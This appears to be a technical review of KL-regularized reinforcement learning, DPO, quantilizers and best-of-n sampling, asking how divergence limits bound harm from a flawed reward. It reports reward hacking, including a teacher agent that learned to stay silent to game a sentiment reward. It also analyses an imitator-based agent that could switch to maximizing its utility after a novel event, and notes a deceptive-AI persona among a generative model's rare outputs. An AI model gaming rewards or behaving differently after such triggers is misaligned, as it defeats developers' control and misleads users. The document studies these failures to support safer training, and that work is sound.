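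Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the learned reward as given. They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in real RLHF runs rises roughly with the square root of the KL from the reference model, and that it gives little help in choosing β. The problem of choosing β seems to deserve more weight than they give it, because β sets how strong the evidence is and the developer picks its value.

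### How direct preference optimization uses the formula

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Any model can therefore be treated as the optimum for some reward, and a developer can read that reward off the model's own probabilities. The obstacle is Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. DPO avoids it by training on comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in RLHF, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Only the difference in rewards matters, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The predicted probability of preferring a is

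σ( β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] ).

DPO adjusts π until these predictions fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. It needs no separate reward model and no new answers sampled from π during training.

Because the penalty is weak in this example (β = 0.1), the optimal model turns a moderate majority preference into near certainty. A reward gap of 1 between A and C means people prefer A about 73% of the time, or at odds of e ≈ 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, the optimal model would multiply the reference odds of A over C by the same 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, the factor of 22,000 above.

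### Forward KL and the general formula

With forward KL the objective is the average reward minus β KL(π_ref‖π). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the score, so the gain from an extra unit of probability must be the same number, λ, for every answer:

r(y) + β π_ref(y) / π(y) = λ.

Rearranging gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is larger than any reward and takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. There is usually no neat expression for it, but a computer finds it easily when the list of answers is short. In the example λ is 1.083, and A, B and C get 95.94%, 2.40% and 1.66%. A is again 40 times as likely as B. But C keeps over a thousand times as much probability as it does under reverse KL.

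The gap widens as β falls. At β = 0.01, C's probability is 0.18% under forward KL and about 8 × 10⁻⁴³% under reverse KL. As β falls, a bad answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL.

Wu and colleagues give the formula for f-divergences in general. The same balancing argument leads to r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = λ, and so to

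π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where f′ is the derivative of f and (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of that derivative. Putting in f(x) = x log x recovers the exponential formula, and f(x) = −log x recovers the forward one. The factor multiplying π_ref(y) depends on the answer only through its reward. Two equally rewarded answers therefore keep their reference ratio under every divergence the formula covers, so changing the divergence cannot rescue B.

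The formula also lets DPO work with other divergences. The reward becomes β f′(π/π_ref) + λ, and λ cancels when two responses are compared, just as β log Z did. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues built such versions of DPO in 2023.

Wu and colleagues require that π_ref give every answer some probability, that f′ be invertible, and that f′ be undefined at zero. In the cases they cover, f′ falls to minus infinity as the density ratio approaches zero. As an answer's probability nears zero, lowering it further therefore increases the penalty faster than any finite reward can offset, so no answer's probability reaches zero.

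Plain chi-squared fails the last requirement because its derivative, 2(x − 1), is only −2 at zero. In the example, the formula would give A a probability of 152%, B 3.8% and C −56%. The true optimum sets C's probability to zero and divides its share between A and B in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Plain total variation fails because its derivative is −½ at every ratio below 1 and ½ at every ratio above 1, so it can't be inverted. Moving C's 18% to the correct answers, A and B, incurs the same penalty however it is split between them. B can therefore end anywhere between 2% and 20% with the same objective value.

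Adding reverse KL to chi-squared solves the problem because the derivative becomes log x + 2x − 1, which always increases with x and goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero.

| Penalty, with β = 0.1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Forward KL | 95.94% | 2.40% | 1.66% |
| Reverse KL plus chi-squared | 97.55% | 2.44% | 0.011% |
| Reverse KL | 97.56% | 2.44% | 0.0010% |
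| Jensen–Shannon | 97.56% | 2.44% | 0.00000002% |
| Chi-squared | 97.56% | 2.44% | 0 |
| Total variation | 80–98% | 2–20% | 0 |

The Jensen–Shannon row depends on whether JS is defined with the extra factor of two that Wu and colleagues use. Including that factor has the same effect as doubling β and leaves C with 0.00045%, about 22,000 times as much as without it.

### A rare answer with a high reward

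The forward-KL optimum is not always the more cautious one, although it looks that way in this table because it stays closer to the reference model's probability for C. Suppose we add a fourth answer, D, with a reward of 2 and a reference probability of one in a trillion. With β still at 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum gives D a probability of about 3 in 100 million, while the forward-KL optimum gives it 91%.

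Forward KL averages under the reference model, where D has a weight of one in a trillion, so even a huge increase in D's probability barely changes the penalty. The penalty comes almost entirely from the probability that A, B and C lose, and it stays small if they keep 9% between them. Reverse KL averages under the trained model, so D's enormous log ratio adds to the penalty as soon as the model starts giving that answer. With this penalty, D would need a reward of about 3.7 to become as likely as A.

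More generally, the reverse-KL optimum never multiplies an answer's probability by more than exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Forward KL and JS have no such cap. D might be an excellent answer that the reference model rarely produces, or one that the reward model badly overrates. Reverse KL limits how much D's probability can grow in either case, but the cap gives little protection if the errors in the reward can be arbitrarily large.

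### Why "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mislead here

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when a reward is optimized with a KL penalty, reverse KL does not necessarily make the model settle on one kind of answer, and forward KL does not necessarily preserve variety. Many researchers expect these effects, based on how the two directions behave when fitting distributions.

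The intuition comes from cases like fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. When GX-Chen and colleagues used a flexible distribution instead, minimizing KL in either direction recovered both peaks. Large language models are much closer to the flexible case.

The intuition also doesn't apply because the reverse-KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, while training as a whole minimizes the reverse KL to the optimal policy π*, which can have one peak or many depending on the reward, the reference model and β. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives an example in which the reward for each output is proportional to the log of the ratio of its desired probability to its reference probability. The optimum is then exactly the desired distribution, even if that has two peaks.

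Training with a forward-KL penalty does not minimize the forward KL to any fixed target unless all the rewards are equal. When training minimizes the forward KL to a target h, the gradient on an answer's probability is h(y)/π(y), which shrinks as the answer becomes likelier. With the penalized objective, the gradient is r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y), and its reward term does not shrink. Minimizing the forward KL to π* would require training on samples from π*, which are hard to obtain. Methods that train on a model's highest-scoring answers approximate this.

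A run described as using reverse KL may not follow the reverse-KL gradient. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, estimates the penalty on each sampled token as w − 1 − log w, where w = π_ref/π. The average of this estimate is the reverse KL, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that its gradient, which is what changes the model, is on average the gradient of forward KL. Another estimate, half the squared log ratio, has the right gradient on average but the wrong value. Since GRPO applies its penalty token by token, in contexts that the trained model wrote, the forward-KL optimum for whole answers describes it only loosely.

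### Why both directions tend to concentrate

GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability. They test for this by comparing two answers under the reverse-KL optimum, where Z cancels:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The optimal distribution can therefore be concentrated for two reasons. If the rewards differ slightly and β is small, the last term dominates. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as another that the reference model rated equally. If the rewards are equal, as when a checker gives every correct answer to a maths problem a reward of 1, the last term is zero, and a rare correct answer stays exactly as rare relative to a common one as it was under the reference model, however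 low β is. The equal-reward result also holds for forward KL.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two reward peaks. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05. The other had a higher reward, 1, but a lower reference log-probability, about −5.95. The formula predicts that the two peaks will be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the trained distribution, the more likely peak did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

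*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof is correct, but it shows only that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, and no user would ever see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately attributes the collapse to the reward term, with the KL penalty only working against it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare successes earn more.

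In the 2026 version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues still conclude that both directions of KL tend to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region under common settings. They also give the penalty a larger role than in the 2025 version, since it sets both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

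### Rescaling the rewards

If the target distribution is the problem, a developer can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which picks a threshold for a good answer and uses the good answer with the highest reference probability, z, as an anchor. Every other good answer y gets the reward

r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

and answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's bias. In the three-answer example A is the anchor, and B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × ln 40 ≈ 1.37. A and B then each get almost exactly 50%, and C gets 0.0005%.

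The proof that rescaling the rewards equalizes good answers applies only to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues report even coverage under both KL penalties in a simulation, but the forward-KL formula doesn't guarantee it. With the same rescaled rewards in the three-answer example, the forward-KL optimum overshoots, giving B 77% and A 22%.

In the simplest of three tasks used to test MARA, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned the same reward if the format was right. With ordinary rewards and a range of β values, the model ended up giving a single number in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, the model gave both numbers about equally often in many runs and still learned the format.

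The optimum doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs. When two numbers earn equal reward, the optimum keeps them in the same proportions as the original model, so it would eliminate the number 2 only if that was already very rare. A weak penalty probably explains the rest. If the optimum is an even split between two numbers, a model that always gives one of them loses β ln 2 in score. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Random drift during training could easily outweigh such a small loss.

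For the second task, open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model. They then scored it on new prompts with a different reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts. RLOO is the standard algorithm they added MARA to.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
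| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second model's reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the reverse-KL version's gain in variety could be chance. The forward-KL version's gain is less likely to be. On a third measure of variety, based on the meaning of the answers, every trained model scored below the original, including both MARA versions.

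The third task was drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them. MARA modified the rewards of REINVENT, an established algorithm, with a budget of 10,000 evaluations. It found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules in all four comparisons. In one, the count rose from 6,569 to 6,834. In the other three, the gain was at most barely larger than the variation between runs. A broader measure of the molecules' structural diversity did not consistently improve.

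MARA poses a risk for alignment that these tasks do not test. For answers above the threshold, it cancels the part of the penalty that counts against answers that are unlikely under the reference model. This helps when the reward is reliable, as with a correct proof. But if a learned reward wrongly scores a strange answer above the threshold, MARA makes that answer as probable as the best ordinary one.

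Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead address the loss of variety by changing the divergence itself. The formulas above imply that, when rewards are equal, this can increase variety at the optimum less than one might expect, so any benefit would have to come largely from how training proceeds.

### How quickly a learner can find the optimum

So far the reward has been known in advance, but in practice a developer has to learn it from people's comparisons, and the divergence could affect how many are needed. Wu and colleagues study a learner that works in rounds. In each round it receives a prompt, produces two answers, records which one a person prefers, and updates its estimate of the reward. It then uses the general formula to compute the best model for a slightly optimistic version of that estimate, so that it tries answers whose reward is uncertain.

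They measure regret, the total over T rounds of how far each round's model falls below the best achievable penalized score. They prove that regret grows no faster than log T for every f-divergence that meets their conditions, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as (log T)/T. A second algorithm, which avoids a computationally demanding calculation of uncertainty, has a shortfall that shrinks as 1/T once T is large. Earlier work by Gholamali Aminian and colleagues had guaranteed a rate of 1/T for reverse KL but only 1/√T for forward KL, which made reverse KL look fundamentally faster. The new theorem gives both the same rate, and the choice of divergence affects only the constant factor.

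That constant can still be large. It contains the highest possible value of 1/(x f″(x)), where x is the optimal model's density ratio for some answer and f″ is the second derivative of f. This value is always 1 for reverse KL. For reverse KL plus chi-squared it is 1/(1 + 2x), which is below 1. For forward KL it is x, so the bound grows with the largest density ratio. Suppose β is 0.1 and one candidate reward function gives 1 to an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, and 0 to everything else. The forward-KL optimum for that reward gives the answer a probability of 90%, and the constant is at least 900,000. The guarantee can therefore be nearly a million times weaker for forward KL, even though the log T rate is the same. This doesn't prove that forward KL learns more slowly, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on regret.

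Wu and colleagues also ran small simulations with ten possible answers and a linear reward. Adding either chi-squared or forward KL to reverse KL gave a smaller shortfall than reverse KL alone, as expected from the constants. But each shortfall is relative to that divergence's own penalized objective, so the comparison does not show which penalty leads to better answers.

The theorem does not cover plain total variation or plain chi-squared, which fail its conditions. It applies to single prompts and answers, not longer conversations, and assumes that the learner can compute each optimal model exactly, which nobody can do for a large language model. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates. Under these conditions, the learner eventually corrects its mistakes about the reward, but a reward model in RLHF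 may have errors that more comparisons of the same kind never reveal.

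## Quantilizers and limits on rare actions

With a KL penalty, the maximum increase in a rare answer's probability depends on the range of the rewards and on β. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, directly caps the increase at a factor of 1/q. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proved that this cap limits the expected harm from mistakes in the utility function, even if the mistakes are unknown.

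### The cost guarantee

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) a cost that the utility function leaves out. MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores market crashes. Since Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and c(a) is never negative,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected damage is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If trades drawn from the base distribution do $1 of unintended damage on average, trades chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 do at most $100 on average. The designer doesn't have to list the ways a trade could do damage, but does have to believe that the base distribution's average damage is low.

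Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. Suppose a designer accepts only policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single action a and 0 to all others, so the policy can take a with probability at most D(a)/q. The same limit applies to every action, so the designer's condition is equivalent to the cap on the density ratio. The best policy under that cap is a quantilizer, which gives the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next action, and continues until the probabilities sum to 1. The result is about the worst case, so a designer who knows where some of the costs lie can do better, for instance by removing known dangerous actions from the base distribution.

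The guarantee also helps in choosing q. In Carey's version, if the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average estimated utility minus k/q. Suppose the base distribution spreads estimated utility evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.001. The guaranteed performance is then 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q. It peaks at 0.955 when q ≈ 0.045, compared with 0.499 for imitating the base distribution. At q = 0.001 it falls to about zero.

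### A one-in-a-billion action

Suppose the base distribution takes some disastrous action one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can take it at most 100 times as often, or one time in ten million. The quantilizer's reverse KL from the base distribution is ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats.

Now consider a policy that takes the disastrous action 20% of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution. Its reverse KL is

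0.2 ln(0.2/10⁻⁹) + 0.8 ln(0.8/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 3.82 − 0.18 = 3.64 nats.

A KL limit just loose enough to allow the quantilizer would also allow this policy. The log ratio for the disastrous action is large, about 19.1, but its weight in the average is only 0.2. With the action's base probability at one in a billion, a limit of 4.61 nats would let a policy take it 25% of the time. If the action were a thousand times rarer, the same limit would still allow it 18% of the time. To hold the action's probability to one in ten million with a KL limit alone, a developer would need a limit of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability could then change by more than about 0.04 percentage points, so training could achieve almost nothing.

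Ordinary KL-penalized training can lead to the 20% policy. If the disastrous action earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, this policy is the exact optimum at β ≈ 0.052. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the action only about once in 45,000 times, so roughly halving β makes the disaster about 9,000 times more likely.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a reference model writes n answers to the same prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that each answer is picked, assuming no two answers have the same reward. For an answer y, let F be the reference model's probability of writing an answer that scores no higher than y, and F⁻ its probability of writing one that scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability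 Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, because all n answers must score no higher than y and at least one must be y itself.

This expression is at most n(F − F⁻), and F − F⁻ is the reference probability of y, so the density ratio never exceeds n. More simply, an answer can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in one draw.

The reverse KL between best-of-n and the reference model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many earlier papers treated this bound as exact, but Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely answers, where the KL stays below ln 2 however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1, as is usual for long texts. For prompts with only a few likely answers, plotting reward against the formula overstates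 how far best-of-n has moved from the reference model.

The table below compares the three policies, assuming for best-of-n that each individual answer is very unlikely.

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best of 100 | Disastrous action 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible probability of the disastrous action | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 | 200 million |
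| Reverse KL | 4.61 | 3.62 | 3.64 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 94.4 | 0.22 |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 49 | 40 million |

Reverse KL is almost the same for best of 100 and the dangerous policy. Forward KL, TV and JS are much lower for the dangerous policy than for the other two, because it follows the base distribution 80% of the time. Of these measures, only the density ratio and chi-squared are higher for the dangerous policy than for both of the others.

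Best-of-100 has the same cap as the quantilizer but optimizes slightly less. All 100 draws miss the top 1% of answers about 37% of the time, and the best draw ranks at the 99.0th percentile on average, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that best-of-n cannot do better than a quantilizer with the same cap.

### When the base distribution is an imitation

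So far we have assumed that the designer trusts the base distribution. In practice it is usually a model trained to imitate people, which may give some probability to things those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can do such things while keeping KL(agent‖imitator) small. Training the imitator reduces KL(people‖imitator), but even if both of these divergences are small, KL(agent‖people) can be large.

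Their main theorem uses an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction. It gives every program that could have produced the people's actions a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, then updates the weights by Bayes's rule. If an event E has never happened, then for every program that fits the past, another program behaves identically until E happens and then switches to maximizing the agent's utility function. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data cannot change their relative weights. If the switch adds Δ bits of code, the imitator must give it a probability of at least 2^−Δ, so an agent that makes the switch with certainty has a KL of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

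Δ is small when E and the utility function are easy to describe, and it does not depend on how long the agent acts after the switch. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million. An agent with a lifetime KL limit of 13.9 nats could make the switch for certain, and one with a limit of 4.61 nats could make it 38% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, choosing among whole-life policies with the same imitator as its base, could make it only about once in 10,000 times. Capping the density ratio gives much more protection against this failure than a KL limit of the same size.

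More training data helps very little. The amount of data does not appear in the bound and affects it only through E, which must become more complex as simple events stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

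Cohen and colleagues also prove that a TV limit would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. Under a TV limit, only utility-maximizing actions become more likely. Shifting 20% of the probability to a disastrous action counts the same as shifting it to a harmless one, so the agent shifts it all to whatever scores highest. They prefer KL because anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible at any finite KL. That advantage matters less for language models, since softmax gives every text a probability above zero.

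### A teacher who says nothing

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated it. The design of the agent's network capped its total KL from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

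The 20-nat agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, because Mixtral also predicted more silence once both sides had gone quiet. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents used nearly all their budget moving towards the same behaviour, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

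Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total KL budget fixed lowered the KL per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent for agents with a 10-nat budget and became more frequent for agents with a 20-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL instead of KL per token.

It is harder to show whether the agent had moved further from people than from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) of the relevant training conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent's KL from the people who wrote the data exceeds 10 nats. This seems likely, but nobody measured it. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned to earn much less reward than in the others. It also left part of the theory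 untested. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing policies having short descriptions, but silence would be simple whether or not it earned a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead of the divergence. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it, so an action gets zero if even one of those hypotheses rules it out. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. KL(agent‖person) is then at most KL(agent‖imitator), so any upper limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the person. The true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for plausibility is low enough. An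 earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a large model.

### Unseen benefits

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that hidden harm is never negative, so the utility function may overrate an action but never underrate it. Suppose the base distribution picks each of two actions half the time, one with 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other with 1,000 units of hidden benefit. Its average hidden harm is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks the action with the higher estimated utility, so it might do 1,000 units of harm every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Many decisions with long-term effects could be like this.

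Carey finds that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee if unseen benefits have an upper limit, though the guarantee weakens as the limit rises. If only unseen harms are limited, the best strategy is either to maximize the utility function or to imitate the base distribution, depending on the numbers. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recorded human play in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the real aim was to keep moving without falling. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three tasks, because reinforcement learning exploited the flaw each time. They did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where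 the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top tenth contained 38, which may be too few to learn from.

### Repeated choices

Density ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If each decision has its own cost, the guarantee still holds, because the total expected cost is at most ten times the base distribution's. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended this case to an agent that moves between a finite number of states, with an unknown cost for each state. The best policy maximizes average reward minus a constant times the largest ratio between how often it visits a state and how often the base policy does. Kosoy showed that a computer can find this policy efficiently.

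Harm can also depend on the combination of actions. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share each minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a 50% chance. No single choice can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs them as a program, the agent could write any program. A designer could guard against this by quantilizing whole plans instead of single actions. That restores the original guarantee, but the agent then has to choose from complete plans drawn from the base distribution, and good ones may be very rare.

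### Unsafe base distributions

A cap of 1/q gives little protection against a bad action that is already common. If the action's base probability is 1% and q is 0.01, a quantilizer may take it every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model whose base distribution earns an average true reward of 0.31. When the flawed reward favoured rare bad outputs, a policy free to move far from the base rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as optimization continued, while a method that limited this movement ended at 0.60. When the flawed reward favoured a bad output close to the base distribution, the limited method's true reward fell to 0.04.

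Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers using a language model as the base distribution. A developer could prompt it to write as a good person trying to accomplish a task, sample 1/q answers, and keep the best. Going further into the tail gives access to more capable authors, but also to less likely ones, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Jermyn doubts that quantilizing adds much, because whatever makes the result more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since a hundred samples provide about 6.6 bits of selection and 20 bits would take about a million.

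One reply to Jermyn is that quantilizers only need to be safer than agents that don't start from a generative model, which is an easier standard to meet. The reply treats unsafe training data as a bigger concern than the trade-off between safety and selection. It also suggests reducing computation by training a student on the selected answers. Developers already do something similar, and Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2 as a model fine-tuned with best-of-n outputs. But the student can exceed the cap, because it may give a rare answer far more probability than its teacher did.

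The cap helps answer an old objection to satisficers, agents that accept any action above some utility threshold. A satisficer might build a utility maximizer, since that would easily clear the threshold. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as an agent sampling from the base distribution, so the risk is small if people rarely build maximizers.

### How much to optimize

Recent work on limited optimization mostly concerns how strongly to optimize. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how the true reward changes as selection by a flawed reward becomes stronger. Under its assumptions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point, where it is highest or lowest. In the usual case of reward hacking, a developer who could measure true quality could increase n until quality stopped improving. Measurements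 from the same flawed reward would not reveal the turning point.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related, more general result. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But for any amount of information, there is a reward that would improve on present performance if a soft constraint kept the agent close enough to a baseline. The theorem proves only that such a reward exists, so a developer would still have to find it and decide how tight to make the constraint.

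Neither result shows how to build a quantilizer. The *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a co-author of the risk-averse AI proposal called training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it needs no further training, but generating each answer takes n times as much computation.

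## Whether a divergence limit protects against a wrong reward

A quantilizer limits hidden harm by capping the density ratio. Most training methods rely on KL instead, which can stay small while a few rare answers become far more likely. Whether that is dangerous depends on how wrong the reward is for those answers.

Let U be the proxy reward for an answer, V its true quality, and X = U − V the error. Training moves the model from the reference distribution π_ref to a distribution π that favours high U and therefore tends to favour high X too. A useful guarantee would cap how much the average error can rise for a given divergence between π and π_ref.

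### What each limit guarantees

TV controls only bounded errors. If every error lies within a range of width R, the average rises by at most R × TV.

Reverse KL also controls errors with no upper limit, as long as large ones are rare enough. For any s > 0, let Z_s be the average of exp(sX) under π_ref, and let π_s be the reference distribution tilted by exp(sX), the same form as the KL-penalized optimum. KL(π‖π_s) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

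average of X under π ≤ ( KL(π‖π_ref) + log Z_s ) / s.

The inequality limits the average error only if Z_s is finite for some positive s. This requires the errors to be light-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s limits the rise in average error to σ√(2 KL), or about 4.5σ at 10 nats. For exponentially distributed errors with an average of 1, a policy 10 nats away can raise the average to 13.6. If the errors are heavy-tailed, Z_s is infinite for every positive s and the inequality gives no limit.

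A limit on chi-squared bounds the rise in the average error whenever the error has finite variance under π_ref. The rise equals the average, under π_ref, of (π/π_ref − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most σ√χ², where σ is the error's standard deviation under π_ref. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove a similar bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They show that the average error after training is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training data. They also split the multiplier into one factor for the change in answers and another for the change in prompts, since users may send prompts that the labellers never saw.

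The chi-squared bound covers more kinds of error than the KL bound, but it can be much looser when the errors have light tails. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chi-squared bound is therefore at least 148σ, while the KL bound is 4.5σ.

If the reward error changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers, the average error changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance, regardless of the error's tails. It is hard to find a distance that makes L small. If distance is based on wording, for example, adding "not" barely moves an answer, but it can turn a correct answer into a false one that the reward model still scores highly.

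| Limit on | Errors it controls | Largest rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Within a range of width R | R × TV |
| Forward KL | Within a range of width R | R × √(KL/2) |
| Jensen–Shannon | Within a range of width R | R × √(2 JS) |
| Reverse KL | Light upper tail | σ√(2 KL) if the errors are normal |
| Chi-squared, trained model first | Finite variance σ² | σ√χ² |
| Maximum density ratio M | Non-negative, with finite average m | (M − 1) × m |
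| Wasserstein | Slope of at most L | L × distance |

### Why forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation fail

A limit on forward KL, JS or TV gives no protection when the reward's error has no upper limit, even if the error's tail is light. Suppose a policy follows the reference model with probability 1 − α, and otherwise picks an answer whose error exceeds t. The policy gives every answer at least 1 − α times its reference probability, so its forward KL is at most −log(1 − α), which is close to α when α is small. Its TV is at most α and its JS at most α ln 2. The average error rises by at least roughly αt, and t can be made as large as we like without changing these bounds.

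Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, α = 0.01 and t = 10,000. The average error rises by about 100, while forward KL and TV stay at about 0.01 and JS stays below 0.007. Reverse KL is about 500,000 nats, because the reference model almost never produces an answer with such a large error. Raising t further increases the average error without limit but leaves the upper bounds on forward KL, TV and JS unchanged.

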